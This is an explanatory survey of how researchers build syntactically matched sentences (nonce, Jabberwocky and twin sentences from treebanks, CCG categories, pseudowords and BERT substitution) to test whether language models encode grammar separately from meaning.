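# Syntactically equivalent sentences as a test of what language models represent

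## What are syntactically equivalent sentences, and what are they meant to control for?

Syntactically equivalent sentences have the same grammatical structure but different content words. For example, "The old gardener watered the green tree" and "The young lawyer read the long letter" both have a past-tense verb between a subject and an object that each consist of an article, an adjective and a noun, but they share only the word "the".

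Linguists have long written sentences like these by hand. Researchers who study language models (the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text) now generate thousands of them to find out what a model computes about a sentence. The model might compute something like a grammatical analysis that identifies the subject and object, or little more than a record of which words occurred and which words they usually appear with. It is hard to tell which from ordinary text, because grammar and meaning are usually correlated there. Changing the words while keeping the structure separates the two, at least in principle.

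### Grammar without sense

The best-known sentence of this kind is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) compared it with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but any speaker of English recognises that only the first is grammatical, so being grammatical is not the same as being meaningful. Speakers also read the first aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence and remember it more easily, while they read the second with a falling tone on each word, as if reading a list.

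Chomsky argued that "grammatical" cannot mean "statistically likely" either. Presumably no part of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or its reversal had ever turned up in English conversation, so counts of past usage would not distinguish them. Similarly, a speaker may never have met "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but still knows at once that only "whale" is grammatical there.

Chomsky's point about meaning has held up better than his point about statistics. His statistical argument works against a model that only counts the strings in its training data, but not against one that generalises from one word to similar words. In 2000 Fernando Pereira fitted a fairly simple model of the second kind to newspaper text, and it rated the reversed string about 200,000 times less probable than the original. Today's language models are far more powerful statistical models, and there is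 no longer any doubt that they can assign the grammatical string a higher probability. The open question is what inside them produces that difference.

Others wrote such sentences before Chomsky. Konvička, in *Colorless green ideas and the others* (2022), traces the idea back to the medieval grammarian Thomas of Erfurt, who held around 1300 that "categorical cape" is deviant in meaning but as grammatical as "black cape". The French linguist Lucien Tesnière used a nearly algorithmic method, much like the one computers now apply with better dictionaries. He took a sensible sentence, *Le signal vert indique la voie libre* ("The green signal indicates right of way"), and replaced every lexical word with the next word of the same class in the dictionary. The result was *Le silence vertébral indispose la voile licite*, roughly "The vertebral silence indisposes the licit sail".

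### Representations, trees and probes

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors around it. The vector for a word or sentence at a given layer is its representation at that layer. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) points out that in older models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, the representation at layer 0 reflects only the word itself and its position. Information about the rest of the sentence can enter only at later layers.

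BERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Most of the models behind today's chatbots are autoregressive and predict each word only from the words before it. An autoregressive model's representation of "green" in "the green tree" therefore cannot depend on "tree". The model can represent the link between the two words only at "tree" or later.

Nobody decides in advance what the individual numbers in a layer's vector stand for, so researchers have to find out by experiment where the vector encodes grammar and where it encodes meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) start from this difficulty in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. To find the grammar, researchers need a description of it to compare the vector with.

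The simplest way to describe a sentence's syntax is to sort its words into classes, called parts of speech (POS). Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are content words. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "which", belong to small closed sets and signal most of a sentence's grammatical structure. Lexical information covers which words occur and what they mean, but not how they are arranged.

A dependency tree gives a fuller description. Each word attaches to exactly one other word, its head, except for the root, which is usually the main verb. In the gardener sentence, "watered" is the root, "gardener" and "tree" attach to it as subject and object, and "green" attaches to "tree" as a modifier. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "green" is one link from "tree" and two from "watered". Most of the data in this field comes from Universal Dependencies,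 an open project for annotating many languages consistently. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) describes the project's annotation of dictionary forms, word classes, features such as tense and number, and syntactic relations, which at that time covered 90 languages.

A constituency tree groups words into phrases inside larger phrases. For example, "the green tree" is a phrase inside "watered the green tree". Generative syntax, the version that Chomsky's school developed, also posits nodes that no spoken word fills. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, draws a dependency tree and a generative tree for "The moose ate my pumpkin". The dependency tree has five nodes, one per word. The generative tree has many more, including a node for past tense and a second, silent copy of "the moose".

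To look for a tree in a model's vectors, researchers train a probe, a small model that takes representations as input and predicts some property of the sentence. The standard one for trees is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. In the form that Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, use, it defines the distance between words *u* and *v* as

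d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

where h_u and h_v are the two words' representations at one layer and B is a matrix. Training adjusts B until these distances come as close as possible to the distances in the annotated trees. The language model itself stays as it was. From the predicted distances one can then build a tree and count how many of its links are right. That share is the attachment score: UUAS if the count ignores the direction and label of a link, UAS if the direction has to be right, and LAS if the label has to be right as well.

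When the score is high, the usual conclusion is that the model has encoded syntax. One gap in that inference is well known. A probe measures what somebody could recover from the vectors, and the model may make no use of it. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, give a striking case. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one leaving, although Mary is the nearer noun. On two-way questions about sentences of this type, in three languages, a small model of the Qwen3 family picked the right person 25% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A probe on its representations got about 90%. (The probe's figure comes from whichever layer did best, which flatters it somewhat.)

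### The confound

Matched sentences exist mainly to address a second gap. Suppose a probe places "green" and "tree" close together in the gardener sentence, as the annotated parse tree requires. The vectors may record that one word modifies the other, or only that "green" is a colour and a tree is a thing with a colour. Colour words usually modify nouns for coloured things in the probe's training sentences, and a matrix fitted to thousands of such sentences can pick up that regularity as easily as a grammatical one. Because grammar and meaning both link the two words, we cannot tell from a correct answer which link the probe found.

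People can also guess who did what from the verb and its nouns alone. Given the words "gardener", "tree" and "watered" in random order, anyone would guess that the gardener watered the tree. This takes some knowledge of gardeners, but doesn't require representing the sentence's structure.

Maudslay and Cotterell therefore argued that probing studies up to 2021 had never rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax, because they had evaluated their probes on ordinary text, which is full of semantic cues. A parser only needs to produce correct trees, so its builder can use any cue that helps. But the studies claimed that BERT represents grammar, and supporting that claim requires showing that the correct trees come from syntactic information rather than semantic cues.

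The remedy is to keep the sentence structure and remove the helpful words. The three common ways of doing this remove different things.

| Kind | Example | What is gone | What is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The old gardener watered the green tree | | |
| Nonce sentence | The square rumour boiled the nervous ladder | The fit between the words | Real words, each with its own meaning and usual word class |
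| Jabberwocky sentence | The frobish gralker blicked the sproony drell | Known content words and their meanings | Function words, word order, grammatical endings |
| Syntax twin | The young lawyer read the long letter | The original's words and topic | A sensible fit between the new words |

A nonce sentence is a grammatical but meaningless sentence made of real words, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." "Nervous" and "ladder" rarely occur together, so a probe can't rely on co-occurrence to connect them in a nonce sentence. But it can still infer much of the syntax tree from parts of speech alone, since "ladder" is nearly always a noun and "boiled" is nearly always a verb.

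Jabberwocky sentences, which take their name from Lewis Carroll's poem, remove this help as well. Their content words are invented, but they carry real endings: the "-ed" on "blicked" marks a past-tense verb, while "drell" has only its position to identify it. The price is that the model now has to process strings of letters it has never met in training, and if a probe then fails, the strangeness of the input may be to blame. (The names can confuse. Some linguists say "nonce word" for an invented word, whereas in work on language models a nonce sentence usually has real ones. Konvička likewise notes that Chomsky's example is, strictly speaking, no Jabberwocky sentence.)

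The syntax twin removes the overlap in content between two sentences. If the representations of the gardener sentence and the lawyer sentence resemble each other more than those of random pairs do, a shared topic cannot be the reason. Acevedo and colleagues use pairs such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Even the function words differ in this pair, from "at an" to "behind a", whereas they normally stay the same in the two kinds of nonsense sentence. But the twin is still a sensible sentence, in which "long" goes with "letter" as naturally as "green" goes with "tree", so testing a probe on it would not remove the confound.

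### Words crossed with structure

Four short sentences from *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) show what this kind of comparison can detect. The paper's goal was to extract the structural part of a representation and discard the lexical part.

| | Phrase as subject | Phrase as object |
|---|---|---|
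| "neural networks" | (1) Neural networks are interesting. | (2) I study neural networks. |
| "maple syrup" | (3) Maple syrup is delicious. | (4) John loves maple syrup. |

Sentences in the same row share a phrase, and those in the same column share a structure. We can then compare the vectors for "networks" in (1) and (2) and for "syrup" in (3) and (4) to see which lie close together.

A purely lexical representation would group them by row. "Networks" in (1) would match "networks" in (2) because the word and its meaning are the same, and the change from subject to object would make no difference. A purely structural representation would group them by column. "Networks" in (1) would match "syrup" in (3) because both are subjects, and "networks" in (2) would match "syrup" in (4) because both are objects. "Networks" in (1) and "syrup" in (4), which are diagonal from each other, would not match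 in either representation.

Real representations presumably contain some of both, so what matters is how much closer two words' representations are when the words share a role, both when the word is the same and when it differs. Ordinary text seldom allows this comparison because a difference in role nearly always comes with a difference in vocabulary. For example, "syrup" appears with "delicious", "pour" and "pancakes", while "networks" appears with "train" and "layers". Generated sentences are designed to cover all four combinations of same or different word and same or different role.

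Ravfogel and colleagues extend the same reasoning to pairs of words. They express the relation between two words as the difference between their vectors, and the relation between "maple" and "delicious" in (3) should equal the relation between "neural" and "interesting" in (1). Comparing pairs matters because syntax is largely about relations. A vector that marked a word as a subject could still fail to record which verb the word was the subject of.

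### When two sentences count as equivalent

"Neural networks" and "maple syrup" in the table are not quite the same construction, because "neural" is an adjective and "maple" is a noun. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and treat both words simply as modifiers of a noun. That choice is reasonable, and every study of this kind has to decide which grammatical differences to ignore.

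A criterion C is a rule that assigns each sentence a structural description. Sentences *s* and *t* are syntactically equivalent under C if C(s) = C(t), their words correspond one to one in order, and the content words in corresponding positions differ. The phrase "same structure" has no definite meaning unless C is stated.

The easiest criterion to apply is the POS template, the sequence of word classes. The gardener sentence has the template determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, determiner, adjective, noun. Acevedo and colleagues define their syntax twins this way because programs can assign word classes very reliably. But word classes are coarse. Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, illustrate this with "just thought you'd like to know". "Knew" or "figured" can replace "thought", but "eat", although also a verb, either breaks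 the sentence or changes its structure, because "thought" takes a whole clause as its complement here and "eat" does not. A stricter criterion therefore also distinguishes words by their valency, the number and kind of complements they require.

Another stricter method considers each word's place in the tree. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) defines a word's dependency context as its word class, its relation to its head, and the relations of its own dependents to it. A word can be replaced only by one that occurs in the same context elsewhere in the annotated data. "Ate" in "ate the mango" has an object, so its replacement must be a verb that has been seen with an object. This indirectly controls for valency, which Arps and colleagues say earlier nonce data did not do. Their criticism is reasonable, because without this control "I slept the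 mango" could count as a perfect match for "I ate the mango", even though no speaker would accept it.

The strictest criterion in this family requires sentences to have the same full dependency tree, with every link in the same place and, optionally, the same labels. "Neural networks are interesting" and "Maple syrup is delicious" match only if labels are ignored, because Universal Dependencies labels "neural" as an adjectival modifier and "maple" as part of a compound.

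Jian and Reddy try to avoid using any annotation scheme. They define a relation between two words as syntactic only if there is a set of words X such that replacing one of the two with any member of X leaves the sentence well formed. They then assume that the new sentences have the same structure as the original. This is a sensible working assumption, but a well-known type of ambiguity shows that a replacement can change the structure while leaving the sentence well formed.

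Two sentences can have the same POS template but different syntactic trees. Acevedo and colleagues compare "I ate the mango with a spoon" to "I liked the twist in the plot". Both follow the template pronoun, past-tense verb, determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun. In the first sentence, "spoon" attaches directly to "ate" because the spoon is used for eating. In the second, "plot" attaches to "twist", which attaches to "liked", so "plot" is two links from the verb instead of one. The first sentence can be turned into the second by changing one word at a time, through "I liked the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist with a spoon". Every step is grammatical, yet the structure changes somewhere along the way. Matching the function words as well would not guarantee the same tree, since "I bought the house with a garden" has the same function words as the mango sentence but the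 same tree as the plot sentence.

Acevedo and colleagues checked samples from all their templates by hand and found that each template tends to have a single structure. They add that their design only requires different templates to have different structures. This is a fair defence for short sentences like theirs, which have at most ten words. It would be weaker for long sentences, which can contain several prepositional phrases that could each attach in more than one place.

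The other hard case is a pair of sentences that even the full dependency tree cannot distinguish. "They seemed to leave" and "They tried to leave" have the same word classes in the same order. Universal Dependencies also labels "to leave" as *xcomp* in both, meaning a clause without a subject of its own whose understood subject comes from outside it. But "they" refers to the people who did the trying, while "seemed" gives its subject no such role. Linguists call "try" a control verb and "seem" a raising verb. As *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) explains, the subject of a raising verb is not one of that verb's semantic arguments. A simple test is to describe the weather with each verb. "It seemed to rain" is fine, but "It tried to rain" is odd because trying requires a subject with intentions.

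The sentences with "seemed" and "tried" have different trees in generative syntax. Kennedy follows the common analysis, in which a control verb like "tried" takes a larger clause whose subject is a silent pronoun, while the subject of a raising verb like "seemed" starts in the lower clause and moves up. Lu and colleagues study a pair that is slightly easier to tell apart, "told Mary to leave" and "promised Mary to leave". The basic dependency trees of this pair are also the same, but an enhanced version of Universal Dependencies adds a link from "leave" to whoever leaves, which is a different person in each sentence. For "seemed" and "tried" the link goes to "they" both times, so it does not distinguish them.

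| Criterion | "Neural networks are interesting" / "Maple syrup is delicious" | "ate the mango with a spoon" / "liked the twist in the plot" | "seemed to leave" / "tried to leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS template | Different | Same | Same |
| POS template with valency | Different | Same | Same, if valency covers only the form of the complement |
| Dependency tree, no labels | Same | Different | Same |
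| Dependency context, or tree with labels | Different | Different | Same |
| Generative tree | Different | Different | Different |

There is some evidence that language models draw distinctions as fine as the one in the last row. Kennedy trained structural probes on ordinary dependency trees and applied them to over 33,000 sentences such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". If the vectors encoded only the dependency tree, the distances should have been equal in both kinds of sentence. Distances between content words were longer for control verbs such as "want", as the generative analysis predicts, though distances to the word "to" varied erratically. But the two groups necessarily contain different verbs, six of each, so the original confound returns at a finer grain, and the difference in distance might come from the meanings of "want" and "seem" and have little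 to do with trees.

Chen and Chin compared questions like "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?", in which the lower subject and its verb are always one dependency link apart. In all 13 models tested, the probe put the two words further apart in the "expect" type than in the "see" type, and closer together in the "think" type, at a majority of layers. The shifts were modest, about 5 to 20% of the baseline distance. When Chen and Chin kept the main verb the same and changed only the type of clause after it, the ordering of the "expect" and "think" types held in every model, so the choice of verb cannot explain that ordering. Models may therefore represent sentences differently even when the sentences match in every dependency link.

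## How are words replaced in a sentence whose structure is known?

The most controlled way to generate matched sentences starts from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure linguists have marked or checked by hand. A program replaces the content words and copies the original tree onto the new sentence. Researchers then don't need an automatic parser, which might make mistakes on the resulting nonsense sentences. But the copied tree is only right if the new words fit the old structure, so the methods differ mainly in how much a replacement must have in common with the original word.

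### Same word class and inflection

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, set the loosest condition on replacement words. They took sentences from the Universal Dependencies treebanks of Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian and replaced each content word with a random word from the same treebank that had the same word class and inflection (number, tense and so on). They left function words and punctuation in place, and made nine nonsense versions of each sentence. For example, an English sentence beginning "It presents the case for marriage equality" became one beginning "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance".

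Gulordava and colleagues wanted to test whether recurrent networks, an older type of language model, make a verb agree in number with a distant subject. Each replacement therefore had to have the same number as the original word, so "presents" could become "stays" but not "stay". Some English forms, such as "walks", can be either a plural noun or a singular verb, which could make it unclear which word is the subject. They left out any form that belonged to a different word class in more than 10% of its occurrences in the treebank.

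Gulordava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control valency. For example, "It stays the shuttle" is not good English, because "stay" doesn't normally take an object. This matters little in a test of agreement, because "it" requires "finds" rather than "find" later in the sentence, whatever comes in between. It matters more when the test concerns the whole tree. The copied tree labels "shuttle" as the object of "stays", but a model that correctly encodes the valency of "stay" might not represent "shuttle" as an object, which would lower the probe's score.

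Kasai and Frank, in *Jabberwocky Parsing*, found signs of this problem in 2019 with a neural parser, a program trained to produce dependency trees. They made two versions of a set of newspaper sentences. In one, each content word gave way to a random choice from the 50 most frequent words of its class. In the other, the parser received only the class of each content word and no word at all. The parser did worse with the random words, especially on objects:

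| Relation | Random words | Blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 87.0 | 90.5 |
| Direct object | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Indirect object | 28.6 | 62.5 |
| Clause as complement, with its own subject | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Clause as complement, without its own subject | 69.1 | 70.8 |

(The scores are F1, which combines the share of true links that the parser found with the share of its proposed links that were right.)

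Some advantage for blanks is unsurprising, because Kasai and Frank had blanked out 20% of the words at random while training this parser. Valency is the natural explanation for why objects suffered most, since a random verb often can't take the object that the tree assigns to it. However, the largest gap is based on few cases, because indirect objects are rare. Complement clauses also lost only about two points, even though they depend on the verb's valency just as much as objects do.

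### Same place in the tree

A stricter condition is that the replacement must have occurred in the same dependency context, meaning with the same word class and the same kinds of links. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, first applied it to the Penn Treebank, a large annotated collection of English that includes many newspaper articles. They replaced either a third or two thirds of all the words, including function words. The replacements fairly often didn't fit. With a third of the words replaced, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group". With two thirds replaced, it starts "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls", where a stray "s", presumably left over from a contraction like "it's", replaces "is". Arps, Samih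 and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sentences may be ungrammatical.

Their next system, SPUD (Semantically Perturbed Universal Dependencies), replaces only content words. Arps and colleagues built versions for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. One of their English sentences, "Your cat will adjust quickly", shows how it works:

| Word | Class | Relation to its head | Its own dependents | Replacement |
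|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | Pronoun | Possessor of "cat" | None | Stays |
| cat | Noun | Subject of "adjust" | Possessor | health |
| will | Auxiliary | Auxiliary of "adjust" | None | Stays |
| adjust | Verb | Root | Subject, auxiliary, adverb, full stop | starve |
| quickly | Adverb | Modifier of "adjust" | None | inappropriateliest |

1. The program goes through the treebank and records every context in which each dictionary form occurs.
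2. For each content word in the sentence, it picks a random dictionary form that has occurred in the same context. To replace "adjust", it needs a verb that was the root of some other sentence and had a subject, an auxiliary and an adverb. "Starve" qualifies.
3. It looks up the inflected form it needs in two large morphological dictionaries. After "will", this is the plain "starve", and not "starves" or "starved".
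4. It repairs the neighbouring words. If "bicycle" replaces "apple", for example, "an" has to become "a", and the program uses a pronunciation list to decide.

The result is "Your health will starve inappropriateliest". The first two replacements worked as intended, and "starve", like "adjust", needs no object. But the third step seems to have failed for the adverb, because the matching form is "inappropriately".

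Each language needed its own extra rules. In French, "le" and "la" shorten to "l'" before a vowel. Some French adjectives also come before the noun while most follow it, so SPUD replaces an adjective only with one that occurs on the same side. In German, the new adjective must have the same ending as the old one. Native speakers with linguistic training read at least 100 sentence pairs per language, and Arps and colleagues revised the rules in response, over two or three rounds. They knowingly left one problem in the Russian data. Some Russian verbs take an accusative object and others take a genitive one, but the dependency context doesn't include case, so a new verb can have an object in the wrong case.

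To test whether the extra work produced better sentences, Arps and colleagues showed annotators an original sentence and two nonsense versions of it, one from SPUD and one from the 2018 method, without saying which was which. The annotators judged whether each was grammatical and which version was closer to the original in syntax.

| Language | Sentences | SPUD grammatical | 2018 method grammatical | SPUD closer to the original |
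|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 153 | 72.5% | 9.5% | 81.0% |
| English | 39 | 78.2% | 35.9% | 70.5% |
| French | 30 | 86.7% | 0% | 86.7% |

The samples are small, and only one person rated the French sentences, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. They also cast doubt on earlier work, since most sentences from the 2018 method were apparently ungrammatical. The French score of zero is probably largely due to missing repairs, because a single uncorrected "le" before a vowel makes a sentence ungrammatical.

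SPUD expresses confidence that grammatical errors are rare, but its annotators rejected between 13% and 28% of the sentences. The absurdity of sentences like "Your health will starve" may have influenced some of these judgments. Even so, anyone who uses the data should assume that a noticeable share of it is faulty.

The stricter condition also leaves fewer words to choose from. SPUD replaced 83 to 86% of the English nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and adverbs, but only 59% of the verbs. A verb with many dependents often has a context that no other verb in the treebank shares, so SPUD leaves it unchanged. These "nonsense" sentences therefore keep about four in ten of their original English verbs, and the verb often gives more information than any other word about who did what to whom.

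When a word has possible replacements, they may be too similar to the original. SPUD turned "Can you cover for me today?" into "Can you go for me tomorrow?" and "Talked to Craig and the Court today" into "Talked to Emily and the viewer yesterday". Few nouns can modify a verb without a preposition the way "today" does, and most of those that can are also expressions of time. These are extreme cases, taken from a list of sentences to which a language model assigned a higher probability after the replacement. Still, they show that putting a random word in the right context doesn't always produce nonsense.

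### Same combinatory category, unrelated words

*The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron* (Chervenak, University of Maryland, 2025) addresses both valency and the problem of replacements that still make sense. Its method uses Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), which gives each word a category specifying what it combines with, so a verb's category more or less describes its valency. An intransitive verb like "sleep" has the category S\NP, meaning it forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) on its left. A transitive verb like "water" has the category (S\NP)/NP, because it first combines with a noun phrase on its right.

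Chervenak took sentences from CCGbank, a version of the Penn Treebank with CCG analyses, and generated ten candidate sentences from each. Every new content word had to have exactly the same CCG category as the word it replaced and the same Penn Treebank tag, which covers word class and inflection. After correcting agreement and capitalization, Chervenak chose the candidate whose words were least related to one another.

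The measure of relatedness is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which compares how often two words occur in the same sentence with how often they would do so by chance. Let *a* be the number of sentences in the corpus that contain both words, *b* the number with only the first, *c* the number with only the second and *d* the number with neither. Then

LLR = 2 [D(a + b, c + d) + D(a + c, b + d) − D(a, b, c, d)]

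where D of a list of counts is N ln N − Σ k ln k, with N the total of the list and k each count in turn. If the words occur independently of each other, the LLR is 0. Suppose that a corpus has 10,000 sentences, one word occurs in 500 of them and the other in 40. By chance they should share two sentences. If they do share two, the LLR is 0, and if they share six, it is about 5.7.

Chervenak's example is "The company is being acquired", which has only two content words and so only one pair to score:

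| Sentence | LLR |
|---|---|
| The company is being acquired | 6.56 |
| The itinerary is being revised | 1.37 |
| The snafu is being suggested | 0.79 |
| The freezer is being adjourned | 0.02 |

The program chooses the freezer sentence. For a longer sentence, it computes the LLR of every pair of new words and uses the highest value as the sentence's score, so one closely related pair is enough to rule out a candidate. It keeps the candidate with the lowest score.

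This choice probably favours rare words. If two words never occur together, their LLR is roughly twice the number of sentences they would share by chance. This is about 4 for the two words in the invented corpus above, but close to 0 for two rare words. "Freezer" and "adjourned" may have scored 0.02 because neither is common in business news. A probe may fail on such sentences because the words are rare, so it would be better to choose among candidates of similar frequency.

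Chervenak ran each sentence through spaCy, an automatic parser, and discarded it if the result didn't match the original analysis. This removes many failures, but it also favours sentences that are easy to parse. Two people who had shown that they could diagram an English sentence then rated how similar the structures of 80 pairs were. Both judged 85% of the pairs to be matches. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 85% isn't directly comparable with SPUD's 78% for English, because the raters answered a different question and saw only sentences that had already passed the parser.

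Even CCG categories don't capture valency completely. Consider which verbs could replace "put" in "She put the letter on the desk" under each of the three conditions:

| The new verb must match in | A verb that qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word class and inflection | slept | She slept the letter on the desk |
| Dependency context | read, as in "She read the letter on Monday" | She read the letter on the desk |
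| CCG category | attributed, as in "She attributed the letter to him" | She attributed the letter on the desk |

The first result is ungrammatical. The second is grammatical but has the wrong tree, because most readers would take "on the desk" to describe the letter, while the copied tree attaches it to the verb. "Read" qualified as a replacement because Universal Dependencies gives the same label to the place that "put" requires and the day that "read" can do without. CCG avoids this mistake because it distinguishes prepositional phrases that a verb requires from optional ones. But its categories don't specify the preposition, so they don't record that "attribute" needs "to". CCGbank also gives "seemed" and "tried" the same category in "seemed to leave" and "tried to leave".

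### Invented words

An invented verb has no valency of its own, so no sentence can give it the wrong arguments. For this reason, Kasai and Frank tested their parser on blanks as well as on random words. The parser took two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its Penn Treebank class. To simulate an unknown word, they set the first vector to zero and left the second unchanged. The parser then received no spelling, but it still received the information that Carroll's endings carry, such as that a word was a past-tense verb.

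They also raised the more basic difficulty that a sentence may no longer have a single correct tree once its words are replaced. In "She blicked the drell on the sproon", a reader can't tell whether "on the sproon" belongs with "blicked" or with "drell", so the tree copied from the original is just one of two reasonable answers. Kasai and Frank estimated the size of the effect by training a second parser on word classes alone. It got 85.4% of links and labels right on ordinary sentences, compared with 92.3% for a parser that also had the words. For parsers of this type, about seven points depended on knowing the words. If a probe scores a few points lower on invented words, the whole drop may come from links that no reader could work out.

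Language models need invented words with a spelling, because they don't take word classes as a separate input and so words can't just be blanked out. Maudslay and Cotterell started from a database of 358,534 invented English words, or pseudowords. They took a small part of it, which an earlier researcher had checked by hand for plausibility, and added regular endings by rule. This gave them 1,361 different words, or 2,377 if a word is counted once for each grammatical form it can serve as. A word ending in "-s", for example, can be a plural noun or a present-tense verb. They then replaced words in the test portion of an English treebank with random pseudowords, wherever they had one with the right word class and inflection. "Enjoyed" became "povicated", and "presentations" became "briticists".

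This was enough to test probes but not to train them. Maudslay and Cotterell say training would have required more pseudowords than they had. Methods that use real words don't have this problem. Arps notes in *Creating Nonsensical Dependency Treebanks for Multiple Languages* that random replacement can turn one treebank into any number of nonsense treebanks with the same structures.

The more serious weakness of pseudowords is what happens to them inside the model. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and it splits any word that isn't in the vocabulary into pieces that are. A multilingual version of BERT, for example, splits the unusual spelling "accordeon" into "accord" and "eon". An invented word like "povicated" will nearly always be split as well. This causes several problems:

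- The pieces are not meaningless. "Accord" is an English word that the model has met in many contexts, and its vector brings those associations into the sentence. Pseudowords are supposed to remove lexical information, but in practice they replace it with scraps of other words.
- The sentence gets longer. If three pieces replace one token, every later word moves two places to the right, so the original and the new sentence no longer match position by position.
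- Probes need one vector per word. A common solution, which Arps and colleagues also use, is to average the vectors of the pieces. But if a probe has learned mostly from common words with a single token, it then has to deal with a kind of vector it has rarely met in training.

Chervenak adds that a model can't have learned any syntactic properties of a word that was not in its training data. These problems affect nonsense made of real words much less, though a rare replacement word can also split into pieces.

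### Words without a spelling

Researchers can avoid the splitting by giving the model an invented input vector instead of a spelled word. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* to study how models choose between "a" and "an". A model stores one input vector for each token in its vocabulary, which usually includes a few reserved tokens that no text uses. Kim and Lee replaced the vector of one reserved token with an artificial one, which the model then processed as a single token, like any common word.

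To get realistic vectors, they took the input vectors of roughly 9,000 tokens that ordinarily follow "a" or "an" and computed their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers in the vectors vary together. They then drew 500 random vectors *z* from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance. They had already found a direction *d*, a vector of length 1, that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. This allowed them to set that one property to any value α and leave the rest of the vector unchanged:

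z(α) = z − (zᵀd)d + αd

The middle term removes whatever amount of *d* the random vector happened to contain, and the last term adds the chosen amount.

The artificial words looked statistically normal but didn't resemble any particular word. In a small Llama model, their average distance from the mean was 1.114, compared with 1.111 for real words. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Similarity to the closest neighbour in the vocabulary averaged about 0.7 for real words and between 0.17 and 0.24 for artificial ones, depending on the model. The models could also use the artificial words. When Kim and Lee put one into a Chinese sentence and had three models translate the sentence into English, the models almost always chose "a" with α at the consonant value and mostly chose "an" with α at the vowel value.

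Kim and Lee didn't test sentence structure, but their method could be adapted to do so. For example, a researcher could fit a normal distribution to the vectors of transitive past-tense verbs and sample from it to get a single-token "verb" with no particular meaning. The sampled vector might not keep the word class and valency of the real verbs, because a normal distribution reproduces only their average and how pairs of numbers in the vectors vary together. Any property that depends on a more complicated pattern would be lost. There are also far fewer transitive past-tense verbs than the 9,000 tokens Kim and Lee had, so the estimate of the covariance matrix Σ would be much rougher. The method also only works on models whose weights are available, which excludes most of the strongest ones.

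## How do language models generate matched sentences?

Most text isn't in a treebank, so a researcher who wants matched versions of a story that volunteers heard in a brain scanner, for example, has to get its structure from a program. A treebank also assumes a particular kind of structure, and Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to bring out the structure in a model's representations without first deciding what kind it should be. Some researchers have therefore used a language model to fill gaps in existing sentences, while others have used an automatic parser or asked a chatbot.

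### Filling gaps with BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT to replace words in Wikipedia sentences. Their program works through each sentence from left to right, hiding one content word at a time. It takes BERT's 30 most likely predictions for the gap, drops those of a different word class and picks one of the rest at random. It inserts that word into the sentence before moving on to the next. It never replaces a few dozen specific words, mostly function words. The program made six variants of each of 150,000 sentences, or 900,000 variants in total.

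One variant of "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" is "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created". The order of replacement is fixed, which makes it possible to reconstruct what BERT received at each step:

| Hidden word | BERT's input | Word inserted |
|---|---|---|
| train | When a ___ ticket is purchased, a contract is established | winning |
| ticket | When a winning ___ is purchased, a contract is established | bid |
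| purchased | When a winning bid is ___, a contract is established | announced |
| contract | When a winning bid is announced, a ___ is established | winner |
| established | When a winning bid is announced, a winner is ___ | created |

The sentence is about a lottery after the first step and an auction after the second. By the fourth step it is no longer about a train ticket at all, and "winner" is a natural choice, although it would have been odd in the original. Another variant also began with "winning" but continued with "vehicle", and became "When a winning vehicle is obtained, a competition is introduced". If the program had tried each new word in the original sentence instead, the variants would probably have been about bus tickets and bookings.

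Jian and Reddy later used BERT this way. They start from the original sentence for every replacement, so each variant has only one new word. For example, "just thought you'd like to know" becomes "just thought you'd like to help". BERT predicts each new word from the rest of the original sentence, and Jian and Reddy argue that its predictions therefore respect valency. However, every variant also keeps most of the original's meaning, so a group of these sentences shares a topic as well as a structure.

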